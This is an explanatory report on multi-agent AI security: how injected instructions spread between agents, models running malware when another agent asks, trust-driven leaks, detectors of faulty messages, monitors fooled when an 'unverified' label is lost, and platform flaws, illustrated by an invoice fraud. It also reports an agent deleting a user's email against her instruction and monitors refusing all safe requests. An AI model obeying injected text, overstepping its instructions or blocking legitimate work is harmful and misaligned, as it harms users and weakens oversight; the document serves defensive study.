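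The main proposal is an Agent Capability Registry, a central record of what each agent may do. When a parent creates a sub-agent, it registers a set of tools and powers based on the sub-agent's role. It can't grant anything it doesn't have itself, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. Each time the sub-agent tries to use a tool, software outside the model checks the entry and blocks any tool that isn't listed. The joke-telling agent therefore couldn't run a program, however persuasive the instruction it received. An agent could shut down only the sub-agents it had created.

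Two further mechanisms deal with memory. One divides the parent's memory into labelled segments and copies only those that the child's role allows it to see. The other is a shared log of changes, which an agent checks before it relies on something it remembers, so that deleting an instruction from the parent also cancels the copies. Cai and colleagues explain how each fix would have stopped their attacks, but they don't report testing a working version. They leave correct labelling to future work. This is a hard problem because an injected instruction could easily end up in a segment with a harmless label.

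The registry is still a good idea, and much of it is ordinary computer security. In the invoice chain, it would stop a helper of the email agent from making a payment, because payments wouldn't be on the helper's list. But the payment agent could still send $18,400 to the wrong account, because making payments is its job and the registry doesn't check account numbers.

### What determines how far it gets

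The simplest factor in how far an injected instruction spreads is the number of handoffs. Suppose an instruction has an 80% chance of taking hold in the first agent and a 70% chance of surviving each handoff after that. Its chance of reaching the third agent is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 39%, and its chance of reaching the fourth is about 27%.

Those numbers are invented, but they are close to simulation results in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026). In the simulations, each person has a separate AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't contact one another and only read and write the files that their users share. The researchers plant an instruction in one file. The table shows how often the instruction got at least as far as each assistant in a chain.

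| Assistant in the chain | Illustration | GPT-5.6 Luna, with outside help | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80% | 80% | 38% |
| 2nd | 56% | 57% | 30% |
| 3rd | 39% | 40% | 12% |
| 4th | 27% | 24% | 5% |

The "outside help" was a service the attacker controlled, which restored the instruction's full wording in each new file. Without it, the assistants had to pass on the instruction themselves and it died out sooner, although the DeepSeek test also used a stricter definition of infection. The researchers needed 4,002 development runs to find an instruction that spread through GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, and didn't try the strongest models. This evidence, the most recent here, suggests that better models make such attacks more expensive but don't rule them out.

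The falling percentages aren't very reassuring, because an attacker can send more than one invoice. If each invoice has a 39% chance of reaching the third agent and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten reaches it is over 99%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be fully independent, because a model that resists one invoice will probably resist a near copy, but the attacker can vary the text.

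The calculation also assumes that each agent receives input only from the one before it. If the third agent can read the first agent's source material, the instruction can skip a handoff, as in Lee and Tiwari's tests with a full message history. Similarly, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that far fewer agents adopted the ideology when the infected agent could contact only one other agent, which then had to pass it to the rest. *Topology Matters* (2025) cites earlier studies in which networks where every agent communicates with every other were particularly vulnerable. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) studies the effect of layout without an actual attack, by tracking how a meaningless codeword spreads among five agents arranged as a star, a chain or a fully connected group.

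Real networks are uneven, so a few agents and files cause much more of the spread than the others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that in larger simulations with 30 assistants, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the top 20% caused 69% of the spread. In one run, a single file accounted for 22 of 30 infections. At the pump company, such a file might be a shared supplier list or a template that every agent opens, so it makes sense to check those first.

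An injected instruction can keep spreading for longer if an agent saves it in memory. An agent that forgets everything after each invoice can pass on an instruction only while it's handling that invoice. If it saves notes, it can pass the instruction on weeks later, when nobody connects the problem with the original email. Shared files have the same effect, and wiping an agent's memory may not solve the problem, because the agent can pick up the instruction again from the next file it reads.

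The last factor is whether agents forward text or rewrite it. *AgentWorm* (2026) finds that an instruction stays almost perfectly intact over any number of hops if it travels inside a file, but degrades when each agent has to write it out again. In the unaided DeepSeek test, the assistants more often left the instruction out than reworded it. Papadopoulos and colleagues ran chains of up to ten hops and found that some messages kept spreading while their content changed. For example, a demand for AI supremacy turned into a bland note about keeping the system running, which no longer served the attacker's purpose even though the infection rate stayed high.

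Having agents send each other short summaries probably helps against a self-copying instruction, since summaries tend to drop long, peculiar blocks of text. But in the pump example, a summary would also drop the clues that might have exposed the fraud, while keeping the false claim. "The supplier has changed banks" is short, relevant and easy to repeat, so it can pass through any number of summaries without losing anything the attacker needs.

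## Do agents trust other agents too readily?

The false claim about a new bank account would stop at the first agent that questioned it. Some researchers think models are unusually bad at questioning each other. On this view, a model that refuses a harmful request when it comes from a person or is hidden in a document will carry it out when another agent asks. If so, splitting a job among several agents makes each of them easier to fool, and a safety test in which a person talks to a single model will miss the problem. Triedman and colleagues' GPT-4o systems fit this pattern. They refused to run malicious code for a user but ran it after one agent had reported it to another.

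Agents clearly accept too much from one another, but the evidence is mixed on whether they accept more from other agents than from people.

### Three ways to ask for malware

In 2025, researchers tried to get agents to install malware on the computers running them. In the direct test, the attacker typed the request to an agent that could use a command line. In the document test, a user asked an innocent question, and the agent looked up the answer in a document that also contained the malicious request. In the agent test, one agent read such a document and asked a second agent, which could use the command line, to run the command. Every agent had instructions to work efficiently and securely.

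The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, along with open models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek. In the first version of the paper, 82% of the models ran the malware for another agent. In a revised version, 100% did, because the researchers changed the test. The first version covers 17 models and gives one result per model for each route. For the revised version, the researchers dropped one model, added two, and made six attempts per model on each route. They counted a model as vulnerable if any attempt worked.

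| Source of the request | First version: models that ran the malware | Revised version: models that ran it at least once | Revised version: share of all attempts, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | 7 of 17 | 17 of 18 | 74% |
| A document | 9 of 17 | 15 of 18 | 58% |
| Another agent | 14 of 17 | 18 of 18 | 81% |

The revised figures are better to cite, since they rest on more attempts. But the 100% is easy to misread, because a model with only a one-in-three chance of failing each test would still fail at least one of six tests about 91% of the time. The last column counts all 108 attempts on each route, and it shows a gap of only about seven percentage points between requests from a user and requests from an agent.

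Some of the most striking contrasts in the first version also shrank. In that version, GPT-4o refused instructions from the user and the document to run the malware, but obeyed the other agent. When each route was later tested six times, it ran the malware four times for the user and four times for the agent.

The average combines very different results from different models. The four that best resisted direct requests, Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran the malware in 6 of 24 direct attempts but in 18 of 24 when another agent asked. The other 14 models ran it slightly less often for agents (70 of 84 attempts) than for direct requests (74 of 84). Choosing the models with the lowest direct scores exaggerates the gap somewhat, since some of those scores were probably low by chance, but a threefold increase is hard to explain that way. It looks as though the careful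 models lost much of their caution when an agent asked, while the others showed little caution in either case.

That still doesn't show that the careful models trusted agents more than people. The direct requests and the documents surrounded the command with pushy language that a well-trained model learns to recognise. In the agent test, the first agent could pass on the command without that language. The second agent's instructions also differed. They said that other agents would call on it to complete specific operations, so running another agent's command was part of its job.

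The researchers did not have a user send the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions, so they cannot separate these explanations. The careful models may have been reacting to the wording of an attack, regardless of who sent it.

In a smaller test of three models, the researchers replaced the command line with a tool that only checks whether another computer is reachable. The direct and document attacks still worked, but the attack through another agent failed on all three models because the second agent used only the part of the message that its tool needed. When the tool had an option for running other programs, all three models ran the malware again. A handoff to an agent with a narrow tool can therefore remove an attacker's instruction. But the payment agent in the invoice chain needs an account number to do its work, so it wouldn't ignore a false one.

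### Telling an agent whom to trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) varied how much one agent was told to trust another. In each of its 19 scenarios, one agent holds sensitive information and another wants some of it. In one, a gold company's warehouse catches fire, and an employee named Jay asks the manager for the entry code so he can help save the gold. The manager's instructions say either that she doesn't trust Jay at all or that she trusts him very much. The researchers used three levels of trust, labelled 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and recorded 1,488 conversations between agents.

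They measured leakage as the share of conversations in which the first agent revealed more than the minimum the task required. It rose with trust for all four models:

| Model | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Leak rates also depended on the framework, the software that connected the agents. With low trust, DeepSeek leaked in 12% of conversations on one framework, 26% on another and 38% on a third. With high trust, the rates were much closer together, at 47% to 56%.

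The paradox in the title is that trust is supposed to make agents both better at their work and more prone to leaks. Xu and colleagues report that task success rose with trust, but they give figures only for Llama-3-8B, and these (5%, 22% and 71%) are the same as its leakage figures. The chart they cite for success also plots leakage. They have good evidence that trust increased leakage, but none that it increased success.

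The two may be hard to separate anyway. If the warehouse is burning and the manager trusts Jay completely, giving him the code is arguably the right decision, yet it counts as a leak. The instructions also came from whoever set up the agent, so an agent that shared more with a trusted colleague was partly doing as it was told. Jay is an employee in the story and could just as well be human, so the scenario provides little evidence of how an agent treats other agents by default.

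Companies can make an agent too trusting through the instructions they write for it. For example, a developer who wants the payment agent to stop asking unnecessary questions might tell it that the procurement agent is reliable. That instruction could easily make the payment agent accept a false account number from the procurement agent too.

Urgency increased leakage, which averaged 41% for unexpected or emergency requests and 20% when someone openly impersonated another person, probably because impersonation gave the model more reason to be suspicious. Invoice fraudsters have long relied on urgency for the same reason.

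Xu and colleagues tried two defences on two of the models. One split each secret among several agents, so that no single agent could reveal all of it. The other added a guardian agent that checked answers before they went out. With high trust, each defence cut Llama-3-8B's leakage from 71% to below 40%, and DeepSeek's from 50% to about 40%. But splitting the secret increased leakage at low trust, where DeepSeek's rose from 12% to 21%. The researchers attribute this to the extra messages the agents had to exchange, which their strict measure counted as slight leaks.

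### Do models favour other models?

An experiment with quiz questions comes closer to a fair comparison between people and agents. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 open-weight models questions with one correct answer, and showed each model seven other participants all giving the same wrong answer. The researchers changed only the labels, which described all seven as AI assistants, as humans or as participants of no stated kind.

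When their peers had no labels, the models dropped their own answer for their peers' wrong one in 13.3% of trials. This rose to 17.4% when the peers were labelled as AI assistants. When they were labelled as humans, the rate was 11.8%, which is not significantly different from the unlabelled rate. So the models followed AI peers more than human ones, but only by 5.6 percentage points.

This favouritism probably has little to do with AI as such. Models also favoured their own side when the researchers assigned everybody to a meaningless blue or green group. They followed a wrong majority from their own colour in 16.4% of trials, but from the other colour in only 4.2%. They were also less inclined to follow a majority from a different family of models (6.9%). Companies would naturally describe their cooperating agents as a "team", which may similarly make the agents more likely to follow each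 other.

Adding a dissenter didn't reliably help. When Soffer and colleagues added one participant from the other group who gave the right answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, in 21.4% of trials. In the classic versions of this experiment, by contrast, people usually break with the majority once they have a single ally. A company that adds a checking agent from another supplier shouldn't assume that the other agents will act on its answers.

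Asking the models to reason step by step before answering halved the unlabelled rate to 6.7% and removed most of the group effects. Many current agents reason before they act, so they may show less of this bias. The test also used quiz questions, where following a confident majority is often sensible, and a model might be more careful before sending money.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) finds that a sender's stated track record influenced Qwen3.5-9B more than its stated status did. A message attributed to a professor with a poor record persuaded the model less than the same message with no description of the sender. Judging a sender by its track record is reasonable if the record is true, but the model had only a description to go on.

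The largest effect in that paper came from presenting another agent's response, unaltered, as the model's own earlier response, which made it far more persuasive. If a model had been equally likely to choose either of two answers, relabelling one as its own would have raised the chance of choosing it from 50% to roughly 68% for Qwen, 75% for Llama and 79% for Gemma. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt had about a fortieth of the effect. This makes inherited memory look especially risky. The sub-agents that Cai and colleagues tested received their parent's instructions as part of their own memory, where a model seems most likely to accept them.

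### Evidence of caution

Some older models trusted people more than agents. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the trust game, a standard economics experiment, in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* The first player gets $10 and decides how much to send to the second. The second player receives triple the amount sent and chooses how much to return. A larger transfer suggests more trust, since the first player may get nothing back.

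Most of the models sent more money when the second player was human than when it was another AI agent. Vicuna-33B, for example, sent $0.40 more than usual to a human and $0.84 less than usual to an agent. The malware experiment measured something different, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. An agent can run a colleague's command without forming any view of the colleague, whereas sending $5 to a stranger in a game is a gamble on their goodwill.

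The game is also a rough measure of trust for these models. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90, but it still sent $6.30 in a version where the second player couldn't return anything, so most of what it sent was generosity. Human players sent $6.00 and $3.60 in the same two games, so expecting something back mattered much more to them. The researchers also had each model play a human character with a name, a job and a background, and such a character might well prefer people. The study is evidence that a preference for agents isn't universal, but it is weaker evidence that current agents prefer people, because the models were of the GPT-4, Llama 2 and Vicuna generation.

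Xie and colleagues also told models to trust the other player, or not to. Most sent less when told not to trust, but only a few followed both instructions. This is mildly encouraging for a company that wants its agents to be suspicious. In Xu and colleagues' scenarios, however, telling a model to trust somebody had a large effect.

*The Troy Moment* (2026) gives agents tasks that they can't complete without breaking a rule, such as a ban on editing a protected file. It compares how agents behave after learning that another agent broke the rule and went unpunished, after learning that another agent broke it and was punished, and after receiving a forged authorisation for the edit. One model, Sol, made no protected edits after learning that another agent had broken the rule, whether or not that agent was punished. When models discussed an unpunished agent in their reasoning, they often treated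 the story as a trap or an attempted prompt injection.

So a current model can notice that a message from another agent might be an attack. But the paper attributes a change in behaviour to the forged authorisation combined with the wording of the agent's instructions, not to the other agent's example alone. This result is more worrying for the invoice chain, because a fraudster is unlikely to tell the payment agent that other agents have broken the rules and got away with it, and much more likely to forge an approval.

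### Catching bad messages from inside the model

A model's internal activity might give a clue that a message looks wrong, even if the model doesn't reliably say so. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) start from the view that agents treat every incoming message alike, without checking whether it is reliable. They looked for signs of unreliable messages in the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier piece of text as it reads.

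Researchers built a set of more than 20,000 messages, most of which had exactly one fault. Each faulty message was false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The researchers ran every message through Llama-3.1-8B and recorded how much attention each of the model's 32 heads gave it, averaged over the layers. They then trained six simple statistical classifiers, one for each kind of fault, on those 32 numbers. If any classifier's score passed a set threshold, the software removed the message before the next agent could read it.

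In tests on groups of agents that answered questions and wrote code, the method caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of clean ones. Asking a model to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68%, so the attention pattern contained information that the model's ratings didn't reflect. One attack altered messages so that the whole group refused its task. On physics questions, with every agent connected to every other, the method cut that attack's success rate from 94.6% to 23.5%. Three other attacks, meant to make the group answer wrongly, raised its error rate to between 64% and 75%. The method lowered the error rate to between 47% and 49%, not far above the 43% measured with the method running and no attack.

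Detection was weakest for factual errors. At the chosen threshold, the classifier for false statements caught 91% of them but also flagged 33% of messages that contained none. He and colleagues therefore sent uncertain cases to another model that could search Google.

A message with a false account number is relevant, clear, unbiased, consistent and well written. Its only fault is that it's false, which this method detects worst, and Google can't confirm a supplier's bank details. False alarms would also be a problem. If a company's agents exchange 1,000 genuine messages a month, a 7% error rate means about 70 false warnings, compared with perhaps one real fraud or none. Staff at Studco's credit union ignored their warnings for much the same reason.

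He and colleagues also tracked each agent's record and removed any agent that had more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. This identified every malicious agent in their tests without removing an honest one. The method is suited to catching an attacker who controls an agent and misuses it constantly. An honest email agent that passes on one false invoice a year would stay far below the limit.

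The researchers discuss attackers who know about the detector, but didn't test it against any. They argue that an outsider couldn't see its scores and so couldn't adjust messages to get past it. That seems optimistic, because the detector runs on a publicly available model.

### What developers report

Developers often publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. On other tests of attacks against agents, Mythos 5 did about as well as two earlier Anthropic models. Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In tests related to cyberattacks, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones, a trade-off that also appeared in the simulated laboratory.

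These results make it likely that the malware figures overstate how vulnerable newer Claude models are. They are less informative about handoffs, because an overall prompt injection score applies to messages from other agents only if a model treats those messages like any other outside text, and the careful models in the malware experiment did not. A company choosing a model for its payment agent would need a separate score for requests from other agents.

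### Why agents comply

One explanation is that training teaches models to cooperate. Developers reward models for being helpful, and models often end up agreeing with users who are wrong. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) connects this habit to groups of agents, where a model abandons a correct judgement to follow the majority or a confident agent. Xu and colleagues also blame helpfulness training. This explains well why agents comply so much in general, but not why they would obey an agent more than a person. Developers mostly train models to help people, which should, if anything, make them obey people more.

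Another explanation is that a message from an agent looks like something the model should obey. Ye and colleagues found that models assign a role to text largely by how it sounds, and agents usually send each other short, fluent instructions, much like a user's. The authorship results in *Who Convinced Whom?* fit this explanation, because the same words had more influence when the model took them for its own. On this account, an agent loses track of who is speaking, so it can obey another agent without particularly trusting it. A handoff makes this confusion easier by removing the odd formatting and pushy phrases that might have exposed an attacker.

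The design of the tests probably explains a good deal too. Neither the malware experiment nor the Trust Paradox scenarios gave the receiving agent a record to check the request against or a way to ask the user whether the request was genuine. A new employee whose job was to carry out routine requests from colleagues would usually carry out one that sounded routine.

This last explanation seems the most important for the invoice chain, because it would apply even to a model with no bias towards other agents. The payment agent receives a plausible request to pay $18,400 from the agent whose job is to send such requests. If it refused them all, no supplier would get paid. Telling it to be more suspicious wouldn't help much, because it has nothing to check the account number against.

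## Can a handoff fail when nobody tampers with it?

A payment agent that can't check an account number itself has to rely on earlier agents to report whether anyone confirmed it. Those agents can lose that information even when nobody tampers with it, because each one shortens what it passes on. Summaries tend to keep what moves the task forward, and they can drop a warning that nobody has checked something because it usually doesn't help with that.

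Summer Yue, who uses OpenClaw, ran into a similar problem in February 2026. She had told her agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. This had worked well on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces a long working history with a summary to give the model room to continue. Willison quotes Yue's explanation that the agent lost her original instruction during the compaction. It then began deleting her old email and continued despite repeated messages telling it to stop.

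Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave the same kind of job and the same restriction to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but it deleted email without approval in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the restriction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted email in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the restriction out.

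Stronger models drop restrictions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

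Yue could see her email disappearing, but a claim that has lost its verification status is harder to spot because it reads like any other statement of fact.

### Losing the word "unverified"

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, calls this verification-status laundering: the handoff preserves the claim that an action is authorised but loses the fact that nobody checked it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, earlier described a broader version, in which a weakly supported claim gains standing just by arriving through a channel the system trusts. They point out that agent software commonly treats every tool result as an observation, whether the tool queried a database or had another language model generate a judgement. Their argument is theoretical, while Hu measured how much the lost information changes decisions.

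Hu's tests use a monitor, a model that reads a proposed action and a note about it, then approves or refuses the action. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be acceptable with proper authorisation, such as approving a $9,800 vendor invoice that has no matching purchase order. Hu tested each action with four different notes. The last column gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba.

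| Condition | What the note says about authorisation | Risky actions approved |
|---|---|---|
| No claim | Nothing | 75.1% |
| Marker visible | An agent asserts that the action is authorised, marked "unverified" | 8.9% |
| Marker lost | The action is authorised | 97.5% |
| Explicitly verified | The action is authorised, marked "verified" | 97.8% |

The status-loss effect is the approval rate with the marker lost minus the approval rate with it visible. For this model it is 97.5 − 8.9, or 88.6 percentage points. The model approved the unmarked claim almost exactly as often as the verified one, as though a missing marker meant the claim had been checked.

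Most of the 88.6-point difference comes from losing the "unverified" label, which had kept a lax monitor's approvals low. The monitor approved 75.1% of the risky actions when the note didn't mention authorisation. Adding the claim with the label lowered approval by 66 points, while adding the bare claim raised it by 22. Llama-3.1-8B was stricter. It approved 24% with no claim, 5% with the label visible and 60% with it lost, so the unsupported claim accounted for more of the difference.

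The rate also rose sharply for two models that Hu accessed through their developers' online services, from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

Some models showed almost no effect from losing the marker because they approved risky actions even when the claim was marked as unverified. Mistral-7B approved every risky action with or without the marker. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% with no claim and 99.4% when the note contained a claim plainly marked as unverified, so removing the marker could hardly raise the rate. A company that chose its monitor by looking for a small status-loss effect could easily choose one of these models.

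The marker-lost note also leaves out who made the claim, so Hu tested whether naming the source would be enough. When the note described the authorisation only as reported by the requester, Llama-3.1-8B approved 19% of the risky actions, but Qwen2.5-14B approved 87%. Naming the source therefore appears to be a poor substitute for marking the claim as unverified.

The effect was much smaller on two safety tests written by other researchers. Across nine open models, losing the marker raised average approval from 22.5% to 29.8% on harmful requests from WildGuard, and from 62.9% to 73.5% on unsafe actions from ATBench. In these tests, the note still attributed the claim to a supervisor after losing the marker, and many of the requests were plainly harmful regardless of who had authorised them. Hu picked the 40 original actions because their approval should depend on authorisation, so they show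 the problem close to its worst, but approval of payments should depend on authorisation too.

### What summaries and memories leave out

To find out how often agents lose an "unverified" label on their own, Hu collected 60 summaries and 250 short memory notes, all based on claims with that label. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 then judged whether each one still conveyed that the claim was unverified.

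| Model that wrote the text | Summaries that lost the status (of 12) | Memory notes that lost the status (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5–7, depending on the judge | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0 | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Not tested | 44% |

Overall, 10% to 13% of the summaries lost the status, nearly all of them from the smallest model. Memory notes lost it far more often. Llama-3.1-8B kept the status in all 12 of its summaries but lost it in 90% of its memory notes. The model was therefore able to preserve this warning, but usually dropped it when compressing for storage.

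Commercial memory software has the same weakness. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, which extract facts from conversations for agents to use later. Both were given a casual remark, in five different wordings, that somebody had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Each time, both recorded as fact that she was an administrator.

Lost qualifications may be less common in ordinary business email. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) examined memory notes that a model had written from the emails of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. Of 29 misleading notes, only 2 had lost a qualification such as "reportedly", while the other 27 contained claims that were wrong, invented or inferred. In conversations that Kwon had deliberately filled with hearsay, lost qualifications accounted for 11 of 20 misleading notes. The samples are small and only one person labelled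 them, but they suggest that a company should worry at least as much about its agents making things up as about them dropping qualifications.

### The whole chain

Hu then tested the steps together. One agent proposed an action with an unverified claim, a second summarised it, a third compressed the summary for memory, and a monitor made the decision. The test included 16 safe requests, such as sending a customer a standard receipt.

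| Monitor | Risky actions approved, marker intact | Risky actions approved, after the chain | Safe requests refused, marker intact | Safe requests refused, after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

Approval of risky actions rose to between 57% and 81%. With the marker intact, Qwen2.5-14B had refused every request, even safe ones such as the receipts. The chain made overly strict monitors too lenient, and they weren't good at telling risky requests from safe ones before or after.

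The summariser in this chain was Qwen2.5-1.5B, the worst in the audit, so Hu replaced it with Llama-3.1-8B. The warning's wording then survived in 98% of notes, up from 59%. The two monitors in this test still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, only about ten points less than before. In the better summariser's notes, the authorisation was often the main point and the warning came at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Adding a standard warning to the end of notes that had lost theirs also helped only partly, lowering approval by 15 to 27 points.

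In a test with a single summary between the claim and the monitor, asking the summarizer to preserve the claim's origin removed the effect for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and reduced it for the Qwen models. The chain also made the notes shorter and more assertive, so the missing label probably doesn't explain the whole increase in approvals.

These percentages are not good forecasts of how a company's own agents would behave. Nine of the eleven monitors were open models with at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the risky actions were 40 single sentences that Hu wrote by hand. The monitors could also only approve or refuse, while a real agent might ask a question or hold the payment. For the open models, the "approval rate" is the average probability that the model assigned to approving.

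Kwon's results suggest that stronger models pay more attention to a warning they can see, but even a stronger model can't respond to one that an earlier agent has deleted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 approved no requests based on a note saying that Alice was "probably" an administrator. When the note left out "probably", Claude Sonnet 4.6 granted every request that an administrator would be entitled to make.

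### Telling the monitor to be suspicious

As a remedy, Hu tried telling six open models, each acting as the monitor, that authorisation counts only if somebody has verified it. The status-loss effect disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B but grew for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3.1-8B became much less likely to approve safe requests, even when the note described their authorisation as verified.

Even a monitor that followed the instruction perfectly would have trouble telling checked claims from unchecked ones if summaries kept dropping the labels "verified" and "unverified". A claim described only as "authorised" could be either. Refusing all such claims would block legitimate work, and approving them all would let fraud through.

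Kwon found a similar trade-off with an agent that granted access to company systems based on a remembered note about each employee's clearance. Telling the agent not to trust the note prevented every wrongful approval. But even when the note was correct, all five models passed every request to a human instead of deciding themselves.

Giving the agent a second source of information worked better. When it could also look up the employee's clearance in an official directory, the three models Kwon tested made the right decision every time. The directory in this experiment was always correct, unlike Studco's record of its supplier's bank account.

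### Keeping the status out of the text

Hu concludes that agents should pass the verification status in a separate data field attached to the claim, and that the monitor should read that field directly before it approves anything. Any repair that relies on wording depends on how the next model rewrites or interprets that wording.

Formatting the status as a field isn't enough, because a model can rewrite a field too. Hu gave two summarisers the same status either in prose or in JSON, a format made of labelled fields. Llama-3.1-8B preserved it in all of the prose notes but only 10% of the JSON ones, while Qwen2.5-7B preserved it in 20% to 25% of the prose notes and 85% to 88% of the JSON ones. Ordinary software therefore has to copy the field from one handoff to the next, bypassing the summariser. Hu didn't build or test such a system.

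*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, 2026) reports the closest test. Unsupported claims were passed through chains of five agents, either as text alone or with a record of each claim's status, source, evidence and history. When all five agents ran on the same model, 97% of the claims kept their original meaning to the end of the chain with the record, compared with 63% without it. With a different model at each step, the figures were 96% and 31%.

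These are large improvements, but they measure whether the claim kept its meaning, not whether it was true. A false account number could still reach the payment agent unchanged. Cao and Dou also had the models copy the records themselves. At one step in the mixed chain, the model returned a complete and correct record only 65% of the time, though an ordinary program could copy the records without error.

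Labelled fields have an advantage even when a model handles them. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested how well models preserve a claim's status when compressing notes under tight length limits. Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the status 30% of the time when it was in a labelled field and 14% when it was in brackets after the claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it 56% and 41% of the time, respectively. Even in the best case, the status was lost 44% of the time, which is far too often for payments, but a program can detect that a required field is missing and stop.

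### The notice about the new bank account

Suppose the email agent in the pump example handles the fake bank notice more carefully, saving a note that the supplier reports a new account and that nobody has confirmed the change. Over the next week, the agent compresses its notes to make room and shortens this one to "supplier has changed banks", followed by the new number. When the invoice arrives with the old account on it, the agent passes on the new number from its notes, and the $18,400 goes to the fraudster as before.

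A criminal wrote the notice, but nobody interfered with the agents or the messages between them. The email agent had correctly identified the problem a week before it mattered.

If the warning had survived, the payment agent might have received "invoice matches, pay $18,400 to the new account, change not yet confirmed". Hu's test with the better summariser suggests that even this message could fail, because the approval comes first and the warning reads like an afterthought. The instruction to confirm the change can also weaken in the handoff. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) lists such changes, including one in which a named person's duty to approve something becomes an optional check. "Accounts must call the supplier before paying" could become "consider confirming with the supplier".

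If the status were stored as data, the new account would have a field recording whether anyone had confirmed it by telephone, and the payment software would hold the $18,400 while that field was set to "no". The agents' summaries of the notice would not affect the payment. But the field would have to depend on the actual phone call. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that a field can look validated just because it is neatly filled in. If the email agent could set the field to "yes" after reading a convincing letter, the company would be making the same mistake, but it would look more official.

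## Which weaknesses lie in the protocols and platforms?

If a data field records whether anyone has confirmed a new bank account, ordinary software can protect the $18,400 instead of a model, but only if that software is sound. An attacker who can set the field, or get the payment program to skip checking it, doesn't need to persuade any agent. Such flaws are structural weaknesses, which an attacker can exploit whatever model the agent runs. An attacker can exploit a model-dependent weakness only by deceiving the particular model, as in most prompt injection.

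Suppose the manufacturer's payment program requests an account number from the supplier's server just before it pays, and uses whatever number it receives. A criminal who takes over that server can collect the $18,400. Even the best available model in the payment agent wouldn't prevent this, because no model reads the number. The manufacturer would have to change the program, for example by making it compare the number with the supplier file.

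### 33 findings on three platforms

In *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, Louck (2026) examined three projects for structural weaknesses in software that lets AI agents hire and pay one another. CoralOS is a server that coordinates agents, fetches descriptions of them from a marketplace and pays them in cryptocurrency. Fetch.ai's uAgents is a toolkit for building agents that find each other through a shared directory. The third is the sample code that Google published to show developers how AP2 works.

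The study reports 33 findings and sorts them into classes by cause:

| Class | What goes wrong | CoralOS | Fetch.ai | AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified listings | The software accepts entries from a marketplace or directory without checking that they are genuine | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unverified payee or identity | The software takes a payment destination, or a claim about whose account to use, from a source it hasn't verified | 1 | 1 | 1 |
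| Exposed credentials | A password or key appears where other people can read it, such as in a log | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Separate check and payment | The software checks a payment and records it in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests can both pass | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Missing permission checks | The software doesn't check whether the party making a request is allowed to make it | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Poisoned descriptions | Text in an agent's description persuades a model to do what an attacker wants | 0 | 0 | 0 |
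| Combination of three findings | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first five classes are structural. The sixth depends on the model and has no findings of its own because Louck counts the one relevant case, a poisoned marketplace listing on CoralOS, under unverified listings.

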